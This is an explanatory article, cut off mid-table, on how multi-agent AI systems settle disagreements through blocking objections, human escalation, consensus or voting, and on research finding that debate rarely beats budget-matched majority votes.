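# Blocking objections, escalation to a human, and consensus among AI agents: when debate helps and when it stalls

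## What are the ways to settle a disagreement between AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often some tools, which acts or answers on its own. Companies and researchers now often assign several agents to one decision. For example, one agent writes code and others review it, or five agents answer the same exam question and compare their work. When the agents disagree, the system's designer needs a way to reach a single outcome. The designer can let a reviewing agent block the decision until someone deals with its objection, send the dispute to the human responsible for the system, or require the agents to keep talking until they agree. Counting votes is simpler than any of these, and researchers commonly compare other methods against it.

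### Agents, and why people use several

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Agents generally plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. A model does the reasoning, instructions define the agent's role and limits, memory holds earlier information, and tools let the agent act on other systems, for instance by writing to a database or making a payment. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes an agent from a plain language model by its ability to plan, use tools and keep a memory between interactions.

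The agents in debate experiments are often simpler than these definitions suggest. Kaesberg and colleagues had three agents discuss test questions. All three used the same version of Meta's open model Llama 3 and differed mainly in the expert personas in their prompts. A code-reviewing agent in a company may be able to run the code it reviews, so applying the experimental findings to it calls for some caution.

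Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives three reasons to use several agents. Separate agents keep irrelevant material out of one another's working text, they can search in parallel, and each can specialise in a few tools. IMDA adds that a designer can set each agent's permissions separately. However, teams of agents need more computation. In Anthropic's testing, they typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and the company advises starting with the simplest approach that works.

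Disagreement can arise when one agent reviews another's work. Anthropic recommends a verifying agent that only tests the main agent's work and can fail it. In its sample code, the main agent gets three attempts before the program stops with an error. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, also has an experimental team mode in which agents message one another directly and can challenge each other's findings, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

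### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure for debate. Several copies of a language model answer the same question independently. The program then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. This is one debate round. The program can repeat the round, and must then extract one answer from the final responses.

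Du and colleagues give the example of two agents solving a school math problem. They must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent sets up the algebra wrongly, turns to trial and error, and answers 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gives the correct total, 595. After reading this, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscalculates the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, it answers 595. Du and colleagues point out that debates are not guaranteed to converge, although the ChatGPT-based agents in their experiments usually did.

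Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure into symbols. Suppose N agents debate for T rounds, and write y(i, t) for the answer of agent i after round t. The independent first answers are y(i, 0). In round t, agent i receives the question again together with the previous answers, y(j, t−1), of every agent j that it can observe, its own included, and from these it produces y(i, t). All agents revise at the same time. After the last round a voting function V picks the most common answer:

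outcome = V(y(1, T), y(2, T), …, y(N, T))

With T = 0, no agent reads another's answer, so the procedure is a **majority vote** that selects the most common answer.

The same idea works with a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many answers to the same question from one model, 40 in their main experiments, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this **self-consistency**. A model's answers vary between samples, and they expected different correct lines of reasoning to agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do.

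Both kinds of counting need answers that a program can match, such as the number 595. Two written reviews of a software change will hardly ever have the same wording, so a vote on the change needs a fixed set of options, such as approve or reject. Wang and colleagues note that their method could extend to free text if there were a good measure of whether two answers agree.

### Talking and deciding

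Debate revises the agents' opinions, but a **decision rule** is needed to turn those opinions into one binding outcome. A designer can choose this rule separately from how the agents debate. People often treat the two as one, partly because published debate systems have both built in.

*MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a software framework that lets users choose which agents take part, how they discuss and how the result is decided. All agents may see all messages, each may see only the last message in a chain, they may report to a central agent, or they may argue in pairs before a central agent comes in. The decision can rest on a vote, a required level of agreement, or a judge, which is one agent that reads every solution and picks one or writes its own. Users can combine any discussion pattern with any decision rule.

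Researchers most often compare two rules, voting and consensus. Consensus requires the agents to converge on a shared conclusion during the discussion. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate in legal reasoning, describes voting as a process in which each agent keeps its own line of reasoning and the system combines the results only at the end. To check for consensus, Kaesberg and colleagues had each agent indicate whether it agreed with the previous message. Depending on the version, the discussion ended once more than half, more than 66%, or all of the agents agreed.

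Their voting agents, however, discussed the question for three turns before they voted, and a tie led to another round of discussion and a new vote. In this literature, "vote" can therefore mean a way to end a debate or, as in the majority vote of Choi and colleagues, a replacement for one.

On GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, a project's settings can change how much authority the same review has. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and reviewers comment on it, approve it or request changes. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes is purely informational unless the project has a rule that requires reviews. With that rule, a request from a reviewer with sufficient access blocks the change until the same reviewer approves it. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, only leaves a comment by default, which does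 not count towards the required approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to turn on a setting that makes Copilot's approvals count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though Copilot may write the same review either way.

An approval step can also happen without any review. When a Claude Code agent in planning mode finishes its plan, it sends the lead agent a request for approval, and the program grants the request on arrival without the lead reviewing it. Anthropic relies on permission prompts to check the agent's later edits and commands. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) concludes that adding a reviewer leaves open when the reviewer's recommendation can overrule the agent that originally had the decision.

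### Three designs, four questions

A design for settling disagreements has to specify who can stop a proposal, what counts as settling the dispute, what happens when time runs out, and who is responsible for the result. The table lists the usual answers and includes majority vote for comparison. "Owner" here means the person who is responsible for the outcome and may settle a dispute.

| Design | Who can stop a proposal? | What settles the dispute? | What if time runs out? | Who answers for the result? |
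|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking objection | Any reviewer with the power to block | Someone answers the objection, the reviewer withdraws it, or the owner overrules it | The proposal stays blocked | The owner, who can overrule |
| Escalation to a human | The owner; the proposal waits in the meantime | The owner's decision | A default that the designer sets in advance | The owner, who decided |
| Consensus rule | One agent under unanimity, a large enough minority otherwise | The required share of agents agrees | No decision, unless there is a fallback | The owner, who may have had no say |
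| Majority vote | No single agent, unless its vote is decisive | The count | Rarely matters, except after a tie | The owner, who may have had no say |

A blocking objection and a unanimity rule both let a single agent hold up a proposal. Under a pure blocking rule, the proposal goes ahead unless a reviewer objects, whereas under unanimity an agent can delay it just by staying silent, because every agent must agree first. A designer can also reserve the power to block for a few reviewers, such as the one that checks security.

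The point designers most easily leave open is what happens when nobody replies in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines escalation as routing a decision to a higher authority and resuming only when that authority responds. The authority may be a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. Taken literally, this definition means waiting forever if nobody replies. Two other interruptions in the same scheme have time limits. A paused agent can carry on once an optional timeout expires, while a deferred action that misses its deadline is evaluated again, which often leads to a pause or an escalation. An instruction to "wait one hour" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether the action goes ahead after the hour. IMDA suggests denying the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

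The last column of the table deliberately lists the owner four times. In IMDA's view, the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. Under escalation, the accountable person makes the decision, whereas a vote or a consensus rule can leave the owner accountable for an outcome that the agents reached alone. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, avoids this by keeping its AI reviewers advisory. They may find gaps and recommend revisions, but only the manuscript's owner can approve its scientific validity or release it.

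Real systems mix these designs. An objection may block a proposal at first and go to the owner only if the author and reviewer cannot resolve it. A team that fails to reach consensus may fall back on a vote.

### A disputed database change

In an invented example, an online shop's customer table has a column of old tax numbers. An author agent proposes deleting the column because nothing in the shop's code reads it any more. Three reviewer agents review the proposal independently. The code reviewer confirms this and approves. The performance reviewer also approves, because the table will shrink. The data reviewer objects that a monthly invoicing job, which the accounting department runs on its own server, may still use the numbers. None of the agents can access that server, but the human engineer who owns the database could find out by calling accounting.

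After the reviewers read one another's assessments and revise their own, the data reviewer still objects. A majority vote now would approve the deletion by two to one, as it would have on their independent first answers.

If the data reviewer can block changes, its objection stops the deletion. The author agent can answer the objection with evidence that accounting has retired the job. It can also change the proposal, for instance by hiding the column for two months before deleting it, and the data reviewer may then withdraw the objection. If neither resolves the objection, the column stays until the engineer overrules the reviewer.

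Under escalation, the engineer receives a short summary of the proposal, the objection and the consequences of being wrong. She calls accounting, then approves, rejects or edits the change. If she is on holiday and unanswered requests are denied by default, the column stays.

A consensus rule sends the three reviewers back into discussion. If the rule requires unanimity, the data reviewer might persuade the others, be persuaded by them, or give way merely because it is outnumbered, which is conformity. If no reviewer changes its position before the rounds run out, the discussion has stalled. If the rule requires only a majority, the two approvals are enough and the deletion goes through over the objection, even though the designer calls the rule "consensus".

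A default of "no" protects against bad actions but not against harmful inaction. Here, leaving an unused column in place for another month harms nobody. But if the author agent had proposed an urgent repair to a database that was running out of space, the same delay could have taken the shop offline.

### What counts as a good result

**Accuracy**, the share of decisions that are correct, suits exam questions but can mislead for reviews. If 10 of every 100 proposed database changes are faulty, a reviewer that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no faults. Reviews therefore need two error rates. The **missed fault** rate is the share of faulty proposals that get through, which is 100% for this reviewer. The **false objection** rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer objects to, which is 0% here. In the shop, deleting the column is a missed fault if the invoicing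 job still needs it, and the data reviewer's objection is a false one if accounting retired the job last year.

A team can also look accurate by leaving the hard cases undecided, so accuracy means little without the **share of cases decided**. **Delay** is the time from the proposal to a binding outcome.

**Computation** matters most when comparing debate with voting. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, a debate among N agents over T rounds takes N × (T + 1) answers, because every agent answers once at the start and once more in each round. Five agents debating for two rounds produce 15 answers, against 5 for a majority vote of the same agents. The debate's later prompts are also longer because they contain the other agents' responses. A budget-matched comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation, for example by letting the vote draw on more answers. Without this, an advantage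 for debate may only reflect the extra computation.

Escalation takes human time, which is hard to scale. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical as the number of workflows grows. The engineer can phone accounting about one column, but not about every change her agents propose in a week.

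## Does debate give more accurate answers than a vote?

On exam questions, debate usually gives more accurate answers than one agent working alone. It rarely beats a majority vote by much when both use a similar amount of computation, and it often loses. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, many with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model).

### The result that made debate popular

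Du and colleagues tested debate in 2023 with a ChatGPT-based model, mainly using three agents and two rounds. Debate beat a single agent on all six tasks. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), and from 63.9% to 71.1% on a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects (MMLU). Debate also beat "reflection", in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer.

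The paper also reports a majority vote for three of the tasks. On GSM8K the vote scored 81.0%, so about half of debate's gain there came from having several answers to count, and the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlap. On arithmetic the vote reached only 69.0%, far behind debate. However, the vote used one answer from each of three agents, while the debate used at least six answers because every agent also revised. The paper reports no vote with as much computation as the debate, and no vote at all for MMLU, biographies of computer scientists or the validity of chess moves.

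Du and colleagues also found problems where every agent started with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one. A vote on those first answers could not have produced the right answer, although a vote on more answers might have.

### What a fair comparison needs

Voting over several answers removes many of a model's occasional mistakes, so a debate can beat a single agent even if the agents learn nothing from one another. The fair test therefore compares debate with a vote among agents that do not talk, with the same budget for both.

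Giving both methods the same number of answers is a good start, but a debating agent also has to read. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers cost as many tokens as one debate. For N agents that debate for T rounds after their first answers, and read only the other agents' latest messages, the number is:

N × (T + 1) + T × N × (N − 1) × r

The first part counts the answers the agents write, and the second counts the answers each agent reads from the others. The tokens for an independent answer include the question the model reads and the answer it writes, and r is the answer's share of that total. If the question is as long as the answer, r is 0.5. Five agents debating for two rounds then write 15 answers but use as many tokens as 35 independent ones.

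Efficiency can be measured by running time as well as by tokens. A model can process a long prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, so reading a token takes less time than writing one. Debate therefore looks less efficient when measured by tokens than by running time.

Debate and voting do not always need exactly the same amount of computation for a fair comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the vote must have at least as much computation as the debate to show that debate helps, but a vote that does as well with less computation is enough to show that it does not.

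The choice of baseline changes many published results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies of debate and other multi-agent methods. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system had beaten a single answer and the study also reported a baseline built from several independent answers. Against that stronger baseline, 53 of the 123 wins disappeared, though most of the 53 had been small enough to be noise. The multi-agent system was not ahead in 74% of the 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these proportions do not describe the research literature as a whole.

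Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate scored 56.7% and voting scored 58.1%, but the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate. Debate used about 19,600 tokens per question, and voting used about 14,000.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

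Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Five agents answered each question independently, and the researchers took a vote on these first answers. The agents then debated for two, three or five rounds and voted again. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, when every agent could read all the others' responses. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF asks which of two replies is better.

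| Benchmark | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 47.6% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
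| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| **Average** | **72.1%** | **73.8%** | **70.5%** | **76.9%** |

On average, the vote scores about three points higher than the two-round debate while using a third as many answers, so its lead cannot come from using more answers.

However, almost all of this lead comes from arithmetic. Excluding arithmetic, the two-round debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. On arithmetic, a vote on the first answers would have been right 99% of the time, but after two rounds of debate only 76% of the outcomes were right. The discussion must have overturned a correct result on at least 23 of every 100 problems.

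Debate's best result in the table is on CommonsenseQA, where it beats the vote by 2.7 points. It also leads by about one point on the medical questions, or about two when a central agent combines the answers. On HH-RLHF, the five-round debate leads by two points, but the scores are near 50%, which is close to guessing between two replies. The lead on formal logic is doubtful because another table in the same paper gives 52.4% for the same two-round debate, which is below the vote.

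Llama 3.1 8B did worse with debate than with a vote. A single agent averaged 62.0% accuracy, the two-round debate 69.3%, the five-round debate 67.6% and the vote 72.4%. With arithmetic excluded, the vote still leads the two-round debate by about 2.5 points. Debate beat the vote on formal logic, by less than a point, and on HH-RLHF.

Choi and colleagues repeated two of the benchmarks with the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the two-round debate 94.0%. On HellaSwag, the vote scored 86.7% and the debate 86.3%. Giving the 7B agents personas such as doctor and psychologist helped debate on the medical questions, where it beat the vote 84.2% to 82.4%. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under a simplified model of the agents, debate leaves their expected accuracy unchanged.

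### Other debate methods and more models

These results could reflect one debate procedure or two unusually weak debaters. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods, including that of Du and colleagues, on nine benchmarks. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which gave 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The main baseline was a single agent told to think step by step. No debate method did significantly better than this baseline in more than 20% of the combinations.

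Their results also help explain why earlier researchers had found debate useful. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly and 80.7% when prompted to think step by step. The debate method of Du and colleagues scored 74.7%, so it looks better or worse than a single agent depending on how that agent is prompted. Self-consistency, the single-model vote, scored 82.1%.

Debate did better in some of these comparisons. On MATH, a set of harder math problems, two of the debate methods scored 75.4% and 75.9% with GPT-4o-mini, against 74.0% for self-consistency. AgentVerse, which assigns roles to agents to suit the task, scored 85.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 78.1% for a single step-by-step agent. Zhang and colleagues report no self-consistency result for programming, where simply counting matching answers does not work.

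*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) is the broadest budget-matched test, covering 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In each debate, three agents each answered three times, once independently and twice after reading the others' answers. The vote it was compared with used nine independent answers from the same model. Each benchmark had 100 questions.

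Debate beat one agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Most models already solved nearly all of the arithmetic problems, so there was little left to gain there. Against nine voted answers, the advantage disappeared:

| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
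| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The vote was more accurate than debate on CommonsenseQA, and this was the only difference larger than chance would readily explain. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote and took 1.6 times as long.

Ferreira and colleagues also had the models write biographies of computer scientists, a task on which Du and colleagues had reported a clear gain from debate. Among the claims the judges could check, debate raised the share that were correct only from 54.6% to 55.6%. The share was 64.6% for nine independent biographies, although part of this lead came from how the researchers pooled the claims before scoring them.

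Using different models did not generally make debate more accurate than a vote. The researchers built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. The vote scored about one point higher on average, and debate was ahead in only 83 of 320 team-benchmark pairs. In teams of only strong models, debate had a small but significant lead of 0.4 points. Debate also scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU in five-agent teams that used four different models, with the weakest one appearing twice.

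### How many rounds are worth having?

Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds for ten mixed teams. A vote on the agents' three initial answers was right 84.6% of the time. After the agents read one another's answers once, accuracy rose to 87.2% and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over three more exchanges. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 81.0% after the first exchange to 78.6% after the fourth.

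Each exchange adds three more answers, so this test measures the effect of extra rounds and does not compare debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. But its results fit those of Choi and colleagues, whose debates became less accurate on average as they went on. A designer who wants a debate should probably start with one exchange and add more only if a test on the intended task shows a gain.

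In the 23-model experiments, agents changed from a wrong answer to a right one during debate in 7.6% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Debate therefore improved accuracy on balance, but a vote among nine independent answers improved it at least as much.

### When token limits decide the result

In a debate, other agents' messages take up part of a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) calculates the room left for an agent's own reasoning as the window minus the question, one message from each other agent, and a fixed allowance. More agents or longer messages leave each agent less room to reason, and this technical limit can be mistaken for poor reasoning.

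In the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues, five models that reason at length overflowed their context windows during discussion and returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Debate scored 1.84 points below the matching vote. When the researchers repeated the affected runs with larger windows, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

A token limit can also make debate look better than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate led the vote by about three points across the 23 models when a software setting cut some models' reasoning short. The cutoff hurt the independent answers more, because debating agents could pick up an answer from a peer before they ran out of tokens. With the full token allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

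*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gives a more extreme example. With a limit of 350 tokens per answer on hard MMLU questions, the scoring program could not read 82.2% of the answers from debating Ministral agents by the third round. On average, fewer than two of the ten agents in a team still gave a valid answer. Accuracy under such a limit is a poor measure of how good the agents' arguments were.

### Where debate comes out ahead

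Token limits also matter for one of the more favourable results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited each method to 960 output tokens per question. The vote used three answers. In the debate, two agents answered, rebutted each other and made closing statements before a moderator decided.

With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 43.7% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, and a vote scored 40.3%. On GSM8K, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with a vote. The results were reversed for Ministral 3 8B, with debate slightly behind on MuSiQue but ahead on GSM8K, by 79.3% to 74.7%. However, Ministral scored 90.7% on GSM8K when it answered each question once, without debate or a vote, and the researchers suspect they set the randomness too high when generating the answers for the vote.

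Debate's win on MuSiQue is hard to interpret because debate used far more tokens than voting, though both had the same limit. The median debate used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, and the median vote used 26 to 117. Voting might have done as well if it had used the rest of its tokens to generate more answers.

The small overall gain is the net result of many changes in both directions. Of 300 MuSiQue questions, Llama's debate corrected 47 that the vote had got wrong and spoiled 37 that the vote had got right. Debate helped most on the 74 questions where all three voted answers differed, getting 35% right against the vote's 16%. These results suggest a low-compute rule of voting first and debating only when all three answers differ. The rule scored 45.0% with Llama, against 43.7% for debating every question, and 50.7% with Ministral, against 49.0% for always voting. Both gains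 could be due to chance. The rule would also have skipped debate on 31 of the 47 questions that Llama's debate corrected, because at least two of the voted answers agreed.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, make the best case for interaction between agents. They ran the larger Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many different numbers of agents and rounds, and compared the methods by estimated running time. They also tested **mixture-of-agents**, in which several agents answer, a new layer of agents reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and a final agent combines those into one.

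A single step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much running time, the best vote reached 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%. The vote stopped improving at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving as the researchers added agents and layers. They recommend the vote for budgets up to three times that of a single answer.

These leads are small, given that each score has a margin of error of about three points. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same questions they used for scoring, which favours methods with more settings to try. Still, they saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model, which makes it less likely that the leads are due to chance.

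Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got the opposite result for mixture-of-agents on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 7.2 points below voting with an equal token budget. That test used the 8B Llama and counted every token an agent read in full. Wunderlich and colleagues used a model almost nine times as large and a measure that gives little weight to tokens read. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and nobody has yet separated their effects. A company that mainly cares about waiting time has more reason to try these methods than one that pays by the token.

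A larger model may be a better use of computation than debate or voting. In the experiments of Wunderlich and colleagues, no method got the 8B Llama above 53% on MMLU-Pro. The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single answer per question, and used less computation than the most elaborate 8B set-ups.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

The basic pattern also appears in models other than those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues found it at 32 billion, though only on two benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues found it with commercial models widely used in 2024. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also reports that repeated independent answers beat agent-based methods at fixed budgets.

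Stronger models might still be better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The 70B result and the small lead of the all-strong teams both suggest this. Debate with Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the 23-model pool, also beat the matching vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU and 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA when the agents had very different personas. Each of these scores rests on only 100 questions, so they are weak evidence.

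With models that reason at length before answering, a designer can also let one agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with multi-agent systems at equal numbers of thinking tokens. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count of 96 comparisons from that work, the multi-agent systems were on average 0.7 points behind. This is close to a tie, which favours the single agent because it is simpler to run.

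Direct evidence on the leading models of 2026 is scarce. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate 200 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K. The experiment tested a rule for ending debates early, not whether debate is more accurate than a vote that uses the same compute. These benchmarks would also be a poor test of that question today. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones answer so many standard questions correctly that debate can improve almost nothing.

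For exam-style questions, a vote is therefore the sensible default with models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and a reasonable starting point with larger ones until someone tests them on harder problems. It is less certain that these results apply to reviews than that they apply to larger models, because in most of these experiments every agent received the same question and information. In the online shop, a vote would have overruled the one reviewer who raised the invoicing job.

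## Why can discussion leave accuracy unchanged or lower it?

Discussion leads agents to correct some wrong answers and abandon some right ones. Whether a debate is more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers depends on which change is more common and on whether the agents' mistakes stay independent enough for a vote to cancel them out.

### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues prove that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged in a simple model of agents. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the matching count.

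Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. It then answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. If it reads a right answer from a peer, its counts become 4 and 2 and its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, the counts become 3 and 3 and the belief falls to 3/6. A peer with the same belief is right with probability 0.6, so the agent's expected belief after reading is:

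0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The same thing happens with any counts and any number of peers. Let the right answer have a count of A out of a total of S, so that the belief is p = A/S. The agent reads n answers, each right with probability p. On average, n × p of them add to the right answer's count, while all n add to the total:

expected new belief = (A + np) / (S + n) = (pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

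The same calculation applies in the next round, starting from whatever belief the agent has reached. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a **martingale**. Beliefs still change in individual debates, and some agents become surer of the right answer while others become surer of a wrong one, but these changes cancel out on average.

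The theorem is about one agent's belief, and the team's vote can get worse under the same assumptions. If five agents each have counts of 3 and 2, a vote on their independent answers is right 68.3% of the time. Suppose every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, adds them to its counts and answers again. Each agent's expected belief is still 0.6, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. Because all five agents have added the same answers, a batch of mostly wrong ones pushes them all in the wrong direction. Their errors become correlated, so a vote corrects fewer of them.

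### Where real agents break the assumptions

The calculation requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent is. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. It may not hold for agents that see only their neighbours in a ring, because their beliefs can drift apart, or for a team of different models. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed teams in which all agents see one another and start with equal total counts. The pooled belief of such a team stays constant on average, even though individual beliefs may not.

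A more serious assumption is that agents learn only each other's answers, so a careful proof counts the same as a lucky guess. People hoped debate would help because agents read each other's reasoning. The theorem leaves that reasoning out, so it cannot show that the reasoning is useless. It shows that debate can raise an agent's accuracy only if agents tend to move towards right answers more readily than towards wrong ones.

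Choi and colleagues compared the theorem with the average accuracy of individual agents in each debate round. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy barely changed on several benchmarks. On the medical questions, it was 80.2% after both the first and fifth rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

These figures leave out the first exchange, when accuracy changed most. A single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic before any discussion, but the agents averaged 54.0% after reading one another's answers once. On GSM8K, their accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4% at the same step. Llama 3.1 8B improved on CommonsenseQA, from 67.7% to 71.7%. So the martingale describes the later rounds of many debates fairly well, but not the first exchange, which can lower accuracy a lot and occasionally raise it somewhat.

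An artificial version of the debate gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when agents abandon right answers. Once an agent had given the right answer, the program made it keep that answer for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average across the seven benchmarks was 82.9%, six points above the vote without debate. No real system could do this, since it requires the answer key. The result also somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because an agent that keeps changing its guess on a multiple-choice question will eventually pick the right option, and the program then makes it keep that answer.

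### Right answers turned wrong

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked these changes in teams of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested ten combinations of the models on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, with 100 questions per benchmark and five repetitions. For each team, they compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

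Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, even though the debates used three times as many answers. It fell for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Many of the other changes were no larger than the margin of error, and debate helped some teams. With one agent of each model, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K.

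In this study, more agents changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite across their 23 models. One likely reason for the difference is that some agents in this study were very weak. Mistral answered only 34.0% of the MMLU questions correctly on its own, so a stronger agent in its team often read bad advice.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely to as more peers agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues see this as a sign of social influence. The pattern suggests conformity but doesn't prove it. An agent alone in its answer has some reason to doubt it, since two independent peers that agree are often right. The agent may also have found their reasoning convincing.

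They also tried telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the number of answers that changed from right to wrong, and in many cases the number rose. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about models trained to resist bad arguments.

### Separating peers from revision

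An agent in a debate gets a second chance to answer, a longer prompt and its peers' reasoning all at once. *The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026) tries to separate their effects. It uses teams of ten identical agents that answer once, revise twice and then vote. In the debate, each agent reads the other nine agents' responses. In the "no peers" control, each agent revises its answer without reading any others, under otherwise similar instructions. In the "unrelated reasoning" control, it reads what agents wrote about different problems, which lengthens the prompt without offering relevant advice.

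The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school math problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. The table compares the accuracy of the team's final vote with that of a single agent answering once.

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
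| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

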